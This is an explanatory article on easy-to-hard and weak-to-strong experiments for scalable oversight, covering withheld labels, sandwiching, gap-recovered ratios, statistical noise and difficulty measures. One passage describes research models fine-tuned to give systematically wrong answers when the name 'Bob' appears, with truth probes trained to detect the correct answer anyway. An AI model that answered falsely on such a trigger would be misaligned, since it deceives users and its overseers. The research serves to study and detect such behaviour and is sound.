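# Withholding expert labels on hard problems to test methods trained on easy ones

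## Why withhold labels that experts already have?

An easy-to-hard experiment tests whether an AI system that has learned from easy problems can also solve hard ones. The experimenters take problems that experts have already answered, divide them by difficulty, and give the training method only the answers to the easy ones. They use the answers to the hard ones only to grade the system at the end. This simulates training a system for problems to which nobody has the answers, though it leaves seemingly useful data out of training.

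In machine learning, a label is the correct output that someone has attached to an example, such as the word "spam" for an email or the final number for a mathematics problem. Researchers call the labels they accept as correct the *ground truth*. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. In testing, researchers compare the model's outputs on new examples with labels that were not used in training. Chat assistants also learn from people's ratings of their answers, which are a looser sort of label.

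All of this depends on a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. The general problem is called *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to provide reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after models reach roughly human level.

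This problem starts well below superhuman systems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who hold or are studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. Labels at that level are expensive and contain many errors, so a team training a model for graduate physics may have plenty of correctly labeled high-school questions but very few correctly labeled graduate ones.

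### No answer key

Suppose a research group invents a training method for problems that experts cannot solve, and a model trained with it answers a thousand of them. The group cannot find out how many answers are right, because the only people who might be able to mark them are the experts who could not solve the problems. The group could keep refining a useless method without knowing it.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) study truth probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to judge whether a statement is true. A probe would be most useful on questions that people cannot check. But they write that experiments in fields where experts actually struggle are impractical, because there would be no ground truth to measure progress against.

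Researchers can treat solved problems as if they were unsolved by withholding the answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this with MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. The training method received answers and worked solutions for the easy problems (levels 1 to 3), but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). The paper compares the hard problems in this setup to the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Sun and colleagues could look up the answers to the MATH problems afterwards, which is impossible with an open problem.

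Burns and colleagues are just as frank about the substitution. They note that there will be no ground truth for tasks that people cannot evaluate, but they use ground truth now "for scientific and evaluation purposes".

One could also skip the test and trust that training on checkable work carries over to work that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do AI safety research, lists this among the approaches to training agents on such work. It also describes the remedy for misplaced trust, which is to get better at judging the hard task itself, so that one can validate the easier stand-in. An experiment with withheld labels does this validation on problems that already have an answer key. How much the results apply to problems that nobody can reliably label depends on how closely the experiment imitates that situation.

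### Sandwiching

The best-known version of the idea withholds the experts themselves instead of their labels. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) started from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Its training text contained more about symptoms and remedies than the average Reddit user could draw on, but it did not reliably give the best health advice it could, because by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get good advice from it, and how they would know the advice was good.

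Cotra proposed to "sandwich" the model between people less capable than it at a task and people more capable, and to look for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program then try to match that performance with their own procedure. In another, the task is translation between English and French, and the less capable group is fluent in one language and has at most a dictionary for the other. A commenter on the post added the condition that the experts, and any data from them, be "completely and totally absent from the training process". Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed this more. Withholding the labels on a hard tier of problems imposes the same condition, with the dataset's labels standing in for the experts.

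Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a protocol with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use the technique being tested to work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. They may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts then examine the result and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats the inner loop with revised techniques and ends with a verdict on whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often and how harmfully it fails. A technique that passes should work in the inner loop on the first attempt, because there would be no outer loop to catch mistakes with a system that outperforms every expert.

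For their own first trial they relaxed the protocol, and one of the changes, dropping the experts, leads directly to easy-to-hard experiments. If the task is a multiple-choice test with an existing answer key, the key is enough for marking. They accepted that without live experts, nobody can easily measure the best performance the model could have reached with expert supervision.

The trial used two tests. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story, which made even competent readers non-experts. Participants could question a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters in any way they liked.

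| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75% | 77% |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than either people or the model alone, but lower than the experts. Each condition had 100 questions, and each test had four participants after the team removed one person from each group who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 19% of the pooled MMLU answers given with the highest possible confidence were wrong.

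The trial also didn't fully withhold the labels, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues found little sign of such learning, as accuracy with the model rose by 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. They still list this feedback as a limitation because it removes one of the main difficulties people face when labels are really unavailable, which is deciding when a method has become reliable enough to use.

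Researchers still use the design. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied it to software in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A non-expert answers simple questions about the website they have in mind, and a model writes the professional requirements document. In the large-scale runs, language models replaced both human layers of the sandwich. One played the non-expert, and another did the marking, still using an answer key, which was a target document that the researchers had prepared beforehand.

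Cotra argues from continuity that a technique passing such a test could keep working once no expert is left to check it. If similar tools let people at several levels of ability, in several domains, reproduce the judgments of more capable people, she sees no particular reason for the tools to fail as models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above. She says she is very unsure what work in that regime would look like. The argument is strongest for models just above expert level and weakens as models improve further.

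### From the non-expert to the easy tier

Easy-to-hard experiments also do without the non-expert. In the trial with MMLU and QuALITY, a person answered every hard question with the model's help. In the MATH experiment, no one provides a judgment on levels 4 and 5 until the answers are marked. Until then, the only human input is the labels on levels 1 to 3, which Sun and colleagues assume are high quality. The approach relies on easy-to-hard generalization, meaning how well a model does on hard problems after training only on labeled easy ones. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish their work from attempts to strengthen the human overseer, though they consider it consistent with sandwiching. Mallen and colleagues place their experiments in the same framework. They train probes on the easiest quarter of a dataset, which represents what people can label, and test them on the hardest quarter.

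Withholding labels is much cheaper than running human trials. A team doesn't have to recruit participants or screen out those who know too much, and it can test thousands of problems instead of a hundred. Hase and colleagues also see a use for the experiment unrelated to superhuman systems. If training on high-school questions improves a model's answers to college questions nearly as much as training on college questions does, developers don't need to buy the expensive, error-ridden college labels.

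A test that uses labels on easy problems in place of non-experts loses their ability to cross-examine the model. Bowman and colleagues watched their participants put each answer option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, restart the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and demand quotations from the story. A poor result on levels 4 and 5 therefore leaves open whether people could have labeled those problems with the model's help.

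There is also some disagreement over whether difficulty is the right thing to vary. In a LessWrong post, Ansh describes sandwiching much like the MATH experiment, as withholding the ground truth for some domain and then trying anything else that might raise performance on it. But he doubts that the domains people can check are systematically easier than those they can't. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as AI safety research, and people have simply put more work into it so far. If so, one should train on hard fields with good supervision and hope that the training transfers to other fields rather than to harder problems. This seems plausible for whole research fields, but less so where the checkable and uncheckable problems belong to one subject, as with school and graduate physics. Ansh himself expects that both kinds of transfer will eventually be necessary.

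### Clean labels on easy problems, faulty labels on all of them

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used another stand-in for the limited human supervisor, a small model. They trained the small model on ground truth, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the larger model ends up more accurate than its supervisor, they call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two.

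In a weak-to-strong version of the MATH experiment, the small model would label problems from all five levels, perhaps getting most of level 1 right and most of level 5 wrong. The large model would then train on all of these labels, with no indication of which are correct. In the easy-to-hard version, every training label is correct, and no labeled problem is above level 3.

A large model trained on faulty labels may learn the labeler's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by putting the small model's answer in every prompt, so that copying it took no skill. The large model then recovered almost none of the gap, down from about 20%. In a simpler setup, they flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the small model's. The large model ended up far more accurate than those labels, because random errors have no pattern to copy.

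Correct labels on easy problems contain no mistakes for the model to learn, but they don't determine what it should do beyond level 3, and it may have learned something that works only on simple problems. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change between training and testing but the rule for a right answer stays the same. Burns and colleagues classed easy-to-hard generalization as covariate shift, and said it was unclear whether it or their main setup would prove more relevant. They also checked that the lack of hard examples is a difficulty in itself. Using only correct labels and a fixed number of training examples, they found that test accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into training.

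Which design comes closer to human labeling depends on whether labelers know where their competence ends. An annotator who skips every problem she is unsure of produces something like an easy tier, while one who answers everything, and is confidently wrong about some of the hard problems, produces weak-to-strong data. Burns and colleagues tried to get from the second kind of data toward the first by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the small model was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped being useful at 70% to 80%. People would not necessarily sort their own answers well either. Participants in the MMLU trial were wrong on about a fifth of the pooled answers they were surest of, and a tier of labels made from those answers would have included the same errors. Easy-to-hard experiments assume that somebody has already done this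 sorting correctly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) therefore presents generalization from easy data as something one can *hope* for when supervision on the target problems is poor, and tests it on datasets chosen to resemble such problems more closely than the standard benchmarks do.

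## How is the experiment run and scored?

An easy-to-hard experiment starts with a dataset in which every problem has a trusted answer and some sign of how hard it is. The experimenters then:

1. grade each problem, using either a grade that comes with the dataset, like the levels in MATH, or one they compute, like the number of steps in a worked solution;
2. choose cutoffs that separate an easy tier from a hard tier, and decide whether to keep the problems in between;
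3. train the model on the questions and labels of the easy tier;
4. if the method can use them, also supply the hard tier's questions without their labels;
5. freeze the method, so that the model, the prompt and the settings no longer change;
6. bring out the hard tier's labels and count the correct answers.

### Splitting, training and marking

Hase and colleagues divided MMLU questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science by their existing high-school and college tags. For other datasets, they used their judgment to choose the cutoffs. In ARC, a set of American school science questions, they counted grades 3 to 5 as easy, grades 6 and 7 as medium, and grade 8 as hard. In GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems, they counted problems with two or three reasoning steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. For measures with no natural threshold, such as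 question length, they set the cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles.

Leaving out problems of medium difficulty makes it more likely that the hard tier is harder than anything the model trained on, but it shrinks the dataset. Mallen and colleagues kept only the easiest and hardest quarters of their data. Sun and colleagues kept all of MATH, with levels 1 to 3 as the easy tier and levels 4 and 5 as the hard tier. The five levels occur in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so the two tiers were about equal in size, but a level 3 problem may not differ much from a level 4 one. Hase and colleagues used their middle tier as an extra training set, to see whether accuracy on the hard tier rises as the training problems get closer to it in difficulty.

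"Training" covers several procedures. The lightest one that Hase and colleagues tried, in-context learning, places at most ten solved problems in the prompt. They also trained linear probes, which score each answer option using the model's internal activations, and fine-tuned the models with a technique that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added weights.

Some methods can also use hard questions without their answers. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores candidate solutions, on the easy tier. They then used its scores to reward another model's attempts at problems from all five levels, so the training included hard questions but not their answers. This is fair because people facing a real labeling gap would still have plenty of unanswered questions. But a result obtained with the hard questions isn't directly comparable to one obtained without them.

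The experimenters have to freeze the method before scoring it on the hard problems, because any setting they choose by looking at those scores is influenced by the withheld labels.

Marking is mostly mechanical, but every model in the comparison has to answer in the same way. One of Sun and colleagues' models, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on all five levels, solved 20.6% of the test problems when it gave one answer to each, and 36.2% when they sampled 256 answers and took the most common one. A model trained on easy problems and given 256 attempts would therefore look far better than a model trained on hard problems and given one, whatever the labels had contributed.

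The hard tier also needs its own score, because an overall average can hide a lack of improvement on hard problems. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated by how well people do on them. They trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. The fine-tuned models did better than the same models without fine-tuning over all the test puzzles, but about the same or slightly worse on the hard ones.

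### The floor and the ceiling

If a model trained on easy labels gets 58% of the hard questions right, that score alone doesn't show how well the training worked, because the model might have scored 57% with no training or 80% after training on hard labels. Experimenters therefore also measure a floor, which is accuracy on the hard tier without any training labels, and a ceiling, which is accuracy after training on hard-tier labels. The difference between them is the headroom.

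Random guessing is usually too low a baseline. A guesser gets 25% on a test with four options, but Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, got 48.3% of Hase and colleagues' MMLU questions right with no examples. This *zero-shot* performance depends a good deal on the prompt. On GSM8k, the same model solved only 4.8% of the problems with a generic instruction to think step by step, and 56.2% after seeing eight worked examples. Eight examples can hardly have taught it arithmetic, so the 4.8% must understate what it could already do. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) similarly explains that a large model can do poorly zero-shot because training has not yet brought out its ability.

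If the floor is too low for this reason, some of the improvement attributed to easy labels would have come from almost any examples. One could guard against this by measuring the floor with a prompt that Hase and colleagues built for another purpose. Its examples have the right format but trivial content, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. The floor would then include whatever the model gains from seeing the format.

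To measure the ceiling, experimenters must choose how many hard labels to train on. If one model trains on 1,000 easy problems and the other on 160 hard ones, any difference between them could come from difficulty, quantity or both. Hase and colleagues therefore used equal numbers. Burns and colleagues did the same for their chess puzzles, taking 50,000 from each difficulty range except the one below 800, which had only enough for 25,000.

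Sun and colleagues trained their fully trained models on both the easy and the hard problems, so these models had more than twice as many problems to learn from as the easy-trained models. Comparing the two shows what a developer loses by having no hard labels. The standard ratio instead uses the matched comparison, which shows how useful an easy label is relative to a hard one.

Matching limits the size of the training sets, because measuring the ceiling uses up hard problems that are also needed for testing. The MMLU subset has 1,143 high-school questions but only 603 college questions. Hase and colleagues wanted to train on more, but they limited their probes and fine-tuned models to 160 questions, easy or hard, which left 443 college questions for testing the hard-trained model. In-context learning avoids this problem because it needs only ten questions.

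With so few labels, the ceiling can be low. Fine-tuning on 160 questions usually took 12 weight updates. When Hase and colleagues trained and tested on MMLU questions of both levels, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.3% to 52.8%, while putting ten examples in the prompt raised it to 56.8%. The headroom was therefore 4.5 points with fine-tuning and 8.5 with prompting, for the same model and questions. The ceiling is what one method achieves with a given number of hard labels, and a better method or more labels might go well beyond it.

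### Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues report the share of the headroom that easy training covers. They call it the Supervision Gap Recovered:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on the hard tier. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the models trained on easy and hard labels, and "unsupervised" refers to the zero-shot model. Suppose the zero-shot model scores 50%, the easy-trained model 58% and the hard-trained model 60%. Easy labels then deliver 8 of the 10 available points, so the SGR is 80%. An SGR of 100% means easy labels are as good as hard ones, 0% means they add nothing, and a negative value means training on them lowers accuracy.

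Burns and colleagues use a related measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), in their weak-to-strong experiments. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it in the same way:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

The floor for PGR is the accuracy of the small model that supplied the labels. This can be much lower than the large model's own zero-shot accuracy, and a lower floor raises the ratio. If the floor in the invented example is 40% instead of 50%, the easy-trained model has covered 18 of 20 points, and its score rises from 80% to 90% even though the model hasn't improved. An SGR and a PGR therefore can't be ranked against each other.

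The two measures can even have opposite signs when training makes the large model worse. Suppose the small supervisor gets 30% right, the large model gets 50% with no training and 45% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is then 15/30, or 50%, which sounds like a fair success. Measured from the large model's own starting point, the result is −5/10, or −50%. Burns and colleagues saw something like this in chess, where some large models trained on labels from much smaller ones did worse than with no fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues chose the unsupervised floor because, in their experiments, a large model without training could do much better than a small one with it.

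### How noise moves the ratio

If a model answers about half of 600 questions correctly, its accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 600). This is the typical size of the error from picking these 600 questions rather than others. The table starts from the invented example, then changes one or two of the accuracies by 2 points.

| Floor | Easy-trained | Ceiling | SGR |
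|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | 125% |

So errors of an entirely ordinary size can turn a method that recovers half of the gap into one that beats the ceiling. If the three errors are independent and small compared with the headroom, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

(s / headroom) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)

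where *s* is the standard error of a single accuracy and *R* is the SGR. In the example this comes to 0.26, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 130%. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 would take about 17,000 hard questions. Headroom is worth more than extra questions here, because doubling it halves the error, and one would need four times as many questions to do the same.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) shows the magnification in its results, which list accuracies and PGRs side by side. One accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 becomes a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty grows almost fivefold, as expected from dividing by the implied gap of about 0.21 between floor and ceiling. The ±0.042 therefore seems to leave out any uncertainty in the floor and the ceiling.

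Hase and colleagues do include it, using a *block bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary by recalculating it on many random redraws of the data. They run each experiment five times, with different randomly chosen training problems, and record the outcomes in a grid with one row per test question and one column per run. A cell stays empty if that run used the question for training. They then build a new grid of the same size by drawing rows and columns at random, with repeats allowed, and calculate its SGR. They do this 100,000 times, and the spread of the SGRs gives the interval.

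Redrawing the rows accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, and redrawing the columns does the same for the problems in the training set. Each redraw uses the same rows in all three grids (easy-trained, hard-trained and unsupervised). If it contains many simple questions, all three accuracies rise together, and much of the effect cancels out when they are compared. This makes the intervals narrower than the formula for independent errors would give. The columns are redrawn separately for each grid because the runs have no natural pairing.

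The intervals are still wide. For Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt, the 95% interval around an SGR of 0.97 on the college questions was ±0.59, so easy labels could have helped anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 times as much as hard ones. The interval was ±0.60 on GSM8k and ±0.93 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts. The StrategyQA interval extends below zero. On ARC, which has far more hard questions, the interval was between ±0.10 and ±0.36, depending on the measure of difficulty.

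Hase and colleagues call their results statistically significant, but their table lists a p-value of 0.0788 for both MMLU and StrategyQA, above the customary 0.05. That p-value also seems inconsistent with the MMLU interval, which is far from zero. The intervals are narrower when they test on problems of every difficulty (±0.27 for MMLU), but that test doesn't measure performance on the hard tier alone.

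### When the floor and the ceiling nearly meet

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. In their "capitals" dataset, the question is whether a city is the capital of its region, and the models are trained to say yes in Bob's prompts if it is the region's largest city. They trained truth probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's, to see whether a probe can still identify the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one.

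Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, with 0.5 as chance. This score is then converted into a version of PGR. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Averaged over the datasets, the floor is 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.87, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

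On "capitals", however, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. Mallen and colleagues attribute the small gap to the models' trouble in learning Bob's mistakes. The seven types of probe trained on easy questions get PGRs from −0.93 to −8.43. Based on the rounded figures, the probe with a PGR of −0.93 has an AUROC of about 0.85, which is respectable and only a few points below the floor. The PGR makes this shortfall look much larger because it is divided by the small gap between floor and ceiling.

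The "authors" dataset, about who wrote which book, is worse. Its floor and ceiling are both 0.64 to two decimal places, and its PGRs range from −23.80 to 5.38.

Mallen and colleagues explain that the floor and ceiling are both noisy estimates, so when they are close together, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. They therefore average the AUROC values across datasets before taking the ratio. For one of their unsupervised probes, the plain average of the eleven ratios in their table is about −2.0, but the ratio of the averages is 0.54. Taking the ratio last weights each dataset by the gap between its floor and ceiling, so "capitals" and "authors" have little effect. It is a sensible way to summarize many datasets, but it doesn't make the ratio for any single dataset more reliable.

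The ratio can also be misleading when the ceiling is below the floor. If the floor is 60%, the easy-trained model scores 55% and the ceiling is 54%, both differences are negative and the SGR is 83%, which looks good even though both kinds of training made the model worse. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the floor is above the ceiling, and leaves those cells of its results table blank. Hard examples don't always help. Hase and colleagues found that when Llama-2-70b had to answer StrategyQA questions without writing out its reasoning, it did not generalize at all from hard examples in its prompt.

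Sun and colleagues chose to report plain accuracy for each tier instead of SGR or PGR. Their easy-trained models sometimes did better than models trained on all five levels, particularly after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good solutions. A ratio with full training as its upper limit makes little sense if easy-trained models can exceed that limit.

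Their decision seems right, but the evidence that easy training beats the ceiling is weaker than it first appears. Their best easy-trained model solved 16.0% of the hard problems, and their model trained on all levels solved 13.7%. The test set has roughly 270 hard problems, so the difference is about six problems. The two models also differ in training method as well as labels, since the easy-trained one had reinforcement learning and the other had only fine-tuning on worked solutions. A proper ceiling would have used the same reinforcement learning with hard labels added. Their closest comparison is an earlier reinforcement-learning result with training on all levels, which reached 33.0% on the whole test against 34.0% for their easy-trained model, a difference of five problems in 500.

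### What to report besides the ratio

An experiment's report should always give the three hard-tier accuracies, so that readers can recalculate any ratio, and the numbers of training and test problems. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* calculated PGR for several small supervisors but found that the differences between them gave no meaningful insight, so it used test accuracy in its main text instead.

Differences in percentage points are the next most useful measure because they remain easy to interpret when the headroom is small. In the invented example, the easy-trained model is 8 points above the floor and 2 points below the ceiling. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of 2 points, both differences have a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. The experiment therefore shows that easy labels help, but not whether hard labels would have helped more. An SGR of 80% combines the two findings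 and makes the second look more certain than it is.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports its results as a gap in points. It trains large reward models on a small model's preference labels and compares them with reward models trained on correct labels from the test domain, which serve as the ceiling. When the training and test data come from the same domain, the paper's own method scores an average of 0.11 points above this ceiling, which looks like a tie when measured in points.

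On a new domain the method falls 5.45 points short. The paper splits this gap into the loss that remains even when the original domain has correct labels and the extra loss from using the small model's labels. The extra loss is only 0.23 points, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the change of domain. An easy-to-hard experiment with some errors in its easy labels could use the same split to separate the effect of those errors from the effect of the increase in difficulty.

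It also helps to include a simple baseline. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) supplements PGR with an *outperforming ratio*, which compares the weak-to-strong model with a large model trained directly on the few correct labels available. If the ratio is below 1, training directly on those labels gives better results and takes less computation. In an easy-to-hard experiment, the equivalent baseline is a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the easy tier. Sun and colleagues include one for each of their training sets, which shows how much reinforcement learning adds on the hard tier beyond ordinary fine-tuning on the easy labels.

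## Which problems count as hard, and for whom?

All of these scores depend on which problems go into the hard tier, and a problem can be hard for people, for models or for both. A useful hard tier meets three conditions:

- The imagined labelers (the people whose labels the experiment pretends to rely on) would get many of the problems wrong. Otherwise they could label the tier themselves.
- The model can solve at least some of the problems. Easy labels may bring out an ability that the model already has, but they are unlikely to create one.
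- Headroom remains, so that training on hard labels would raise the model's score by clearly more than the noise.

MATH was at first too hard for the experiment. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released the dataset in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), their best model solved 6.9% of the problems. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 3.0% with a few examples in its prompt and 5.6% after fine-tuning. That 2.6-point difference was too small to measure what share of it easy labels recover. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from the trend at the time that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical. Three years later, Sun and colleagues could run their experiment on MATH with 7-billion-parameter models, and by 2026 the strongest models solved nearly all of it.

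The condition that the labelers would fail concerns people, while the other two conditions concern the model being trained. Researchers therefore have two kinds of difficulty measures, and a problem that is hard by one kind is often not hard by the other.

### Measures based on people

Hase and colleagues start from what makes a problem hard to label. It may require specialized training or a lot of time. People may remain unsure of their answer after finishing, or equally qualified people may disagree even though an objective answer exists. Sometimes experts know a reliable method, such as running an experiment, but it costs too much to use routinely. Few datasets record any of this, so they use six substitutes:

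- grade level, the stage of education at which a person could typically answer the question;
- an expert's rating of difficulty, from 1 to 3 in ARC;
- the cognitive skill that the question requires, according to Bloom's taxonomy, a classification from educational research that runs from remembering through understanding, applying and analyzing to evaluating;
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution written by a person;
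- the length of the question in words;
- the length of the answer in characters.

None of these measures how often people get the problem wrong. Grade level mostly reflects when schools teach a subject, and an adult can easily look up some of what eighth-graders learn. The two length measures are even less direct, since a longer question may contain more premises or just a longer story. Hase and colleagues left out answer length for StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, because it would have separated the "no" questions from the "yes" questions.

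The difficulty levels in MATH follow Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American organization that prepares students for mathematics contests. Hendrycks and colleagues rated the problems people find easiest within a subject level 1 and the ones they find hardest level 5. The opening problems of the AMC 8, a middle-school contest, are often level 1. Problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, are level 5.

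The difficulty levels in MATH are relative to each subject, so they don't rank problems across the whole dataset. MATH has seven subjects, and prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus. A level 4 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a level 3 precalculus problem, yet a split between levels 3 and 4 puts the prealgebra problem in the hard tier and the precalculus problem in the easy one.

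AoPS also rates problems from many competitions on a scale from 0 to 10, which allows comparisons between contests. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of olympiad-level problems, uses these ratings where they exist. For competitions that AoPS doesn't list, it uses ratings from the language model GPT-4o, which was prompted with rated examples. Some ratings that appear to be human are therefore a model's estimates.

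Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 random MATH problems to each of six university students, who had an hour, or three minutes per problem, and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that experts with enough time could in theory solve every problem. Levels 4 and 5 can therefore represent unlabelable problems only if the imagined labelers are ordinary people with little time, since a contest coach could label all of them.

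### How GPQA tested its questions on people

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") comes closer to measuring human failure directly. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. The standard version has 448 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely used testing tool.

A blog post from the GPQA team at NYU describes the procedure. After an expert wrote a question, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer could then revise the question once. Another expert and three people from outside the field then tried to answer it. These non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average and were offered large bonuses for correct answers. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

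According to LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks, the non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web freely. This result is much better evidence than a grade level or a word count that the imagined labelers would fail, because people like them tried the questions.

The experts had trouble too, choosing the writer's answer 65% of the time across all the questions the team collected. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the expert's comments showed that the expert had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other disagreements may come from flawed questions, or from questions whose writers knew something that another specialist in the field did not.

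Most researchers now use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. To qualify, a question must have been answered correctly by both experts, or by one if the other made a clear mistake. In addition, at most one of three non-experts can have answered it correctly, according to Vals AI's leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond*. With only three people, chance matters a good deal. A question that half of all non-experts can answer still meets this last condition half the time, and one that they can only guess at meets it 84% of the time. Diamond as a whole is therefore hard for non-experts, but a fair number of its individual questions may not be.

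GPQA questions can also be hard because they require specialist knowledge, which is much less of an obstacle for a model. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, objects that the dataset tests very specific expertise, since its design requires that generalists fail. A physicist may miss an organic chemistry question for lack of one fact that every organic chemist knows. A language model trained on chemistry textbooks may already have that fact and need little reasoning to use it. GPQA is therefore a reasonable imitation of the case where a model has more knowledge than its supervisors, but a poor guide to how well training on easy problems extends a model's reasoning.

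### Measures based on models

A model-based measure rates a problem as hard if other models fail on it. The simplest version uses *loss*, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the correct answer. Hase and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples each. They recorded how much probability the models gave to the correct answer to a question outside the training set, and averaged this over the training sizes and the four models. A question counts as hard if the models remain unsure of its answer even after a lot of training.

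Hase and colleagues used small models to stand in for people, because they wanted to know whether a model with 70 billion parameters can do well on questions that are hard for weaker models, as a future system might on questions that people cannot label. This measure of hardness works only if the weaker models have some ability at the task. Their loss was so high throughout GSM8k that Hase and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

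*Item response theory* (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it places students and exam questions on a common scale. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, treat language models as the students. They collected existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how models do on standard tests. For MATH, they had results from 4,437 models on 1,324 problems, or almost 5.9 million answers marked right or wrong. The version of IRT they chose, called the Rasch model, gives each language model one number for ability and each problem one number for difficulty:

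P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the model's ability. If the ability is 1.5 and the difficulty is 0.5, ability minus difficulty is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. On a problem with a difficulty of 3.5, the difference is −2 and the same model's chance falls to 12%. An algorithm adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the formula fits the recorded answers as well as possible.

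If every model has attempted every problem, IRT ranks the problems in the same order as a count of how many models missed each one. IRT also places them on a scale where each extra point of difficulty divides a model's odds of success by about 2.7.

Kordi and colleagues also tried more elaborate versions, which allow for guessing or for some problems separating strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. These produced strange results. One version placed problems that no model had ever solved in the middle of the difficulty scale, because it could account for the failures without high difficulty.

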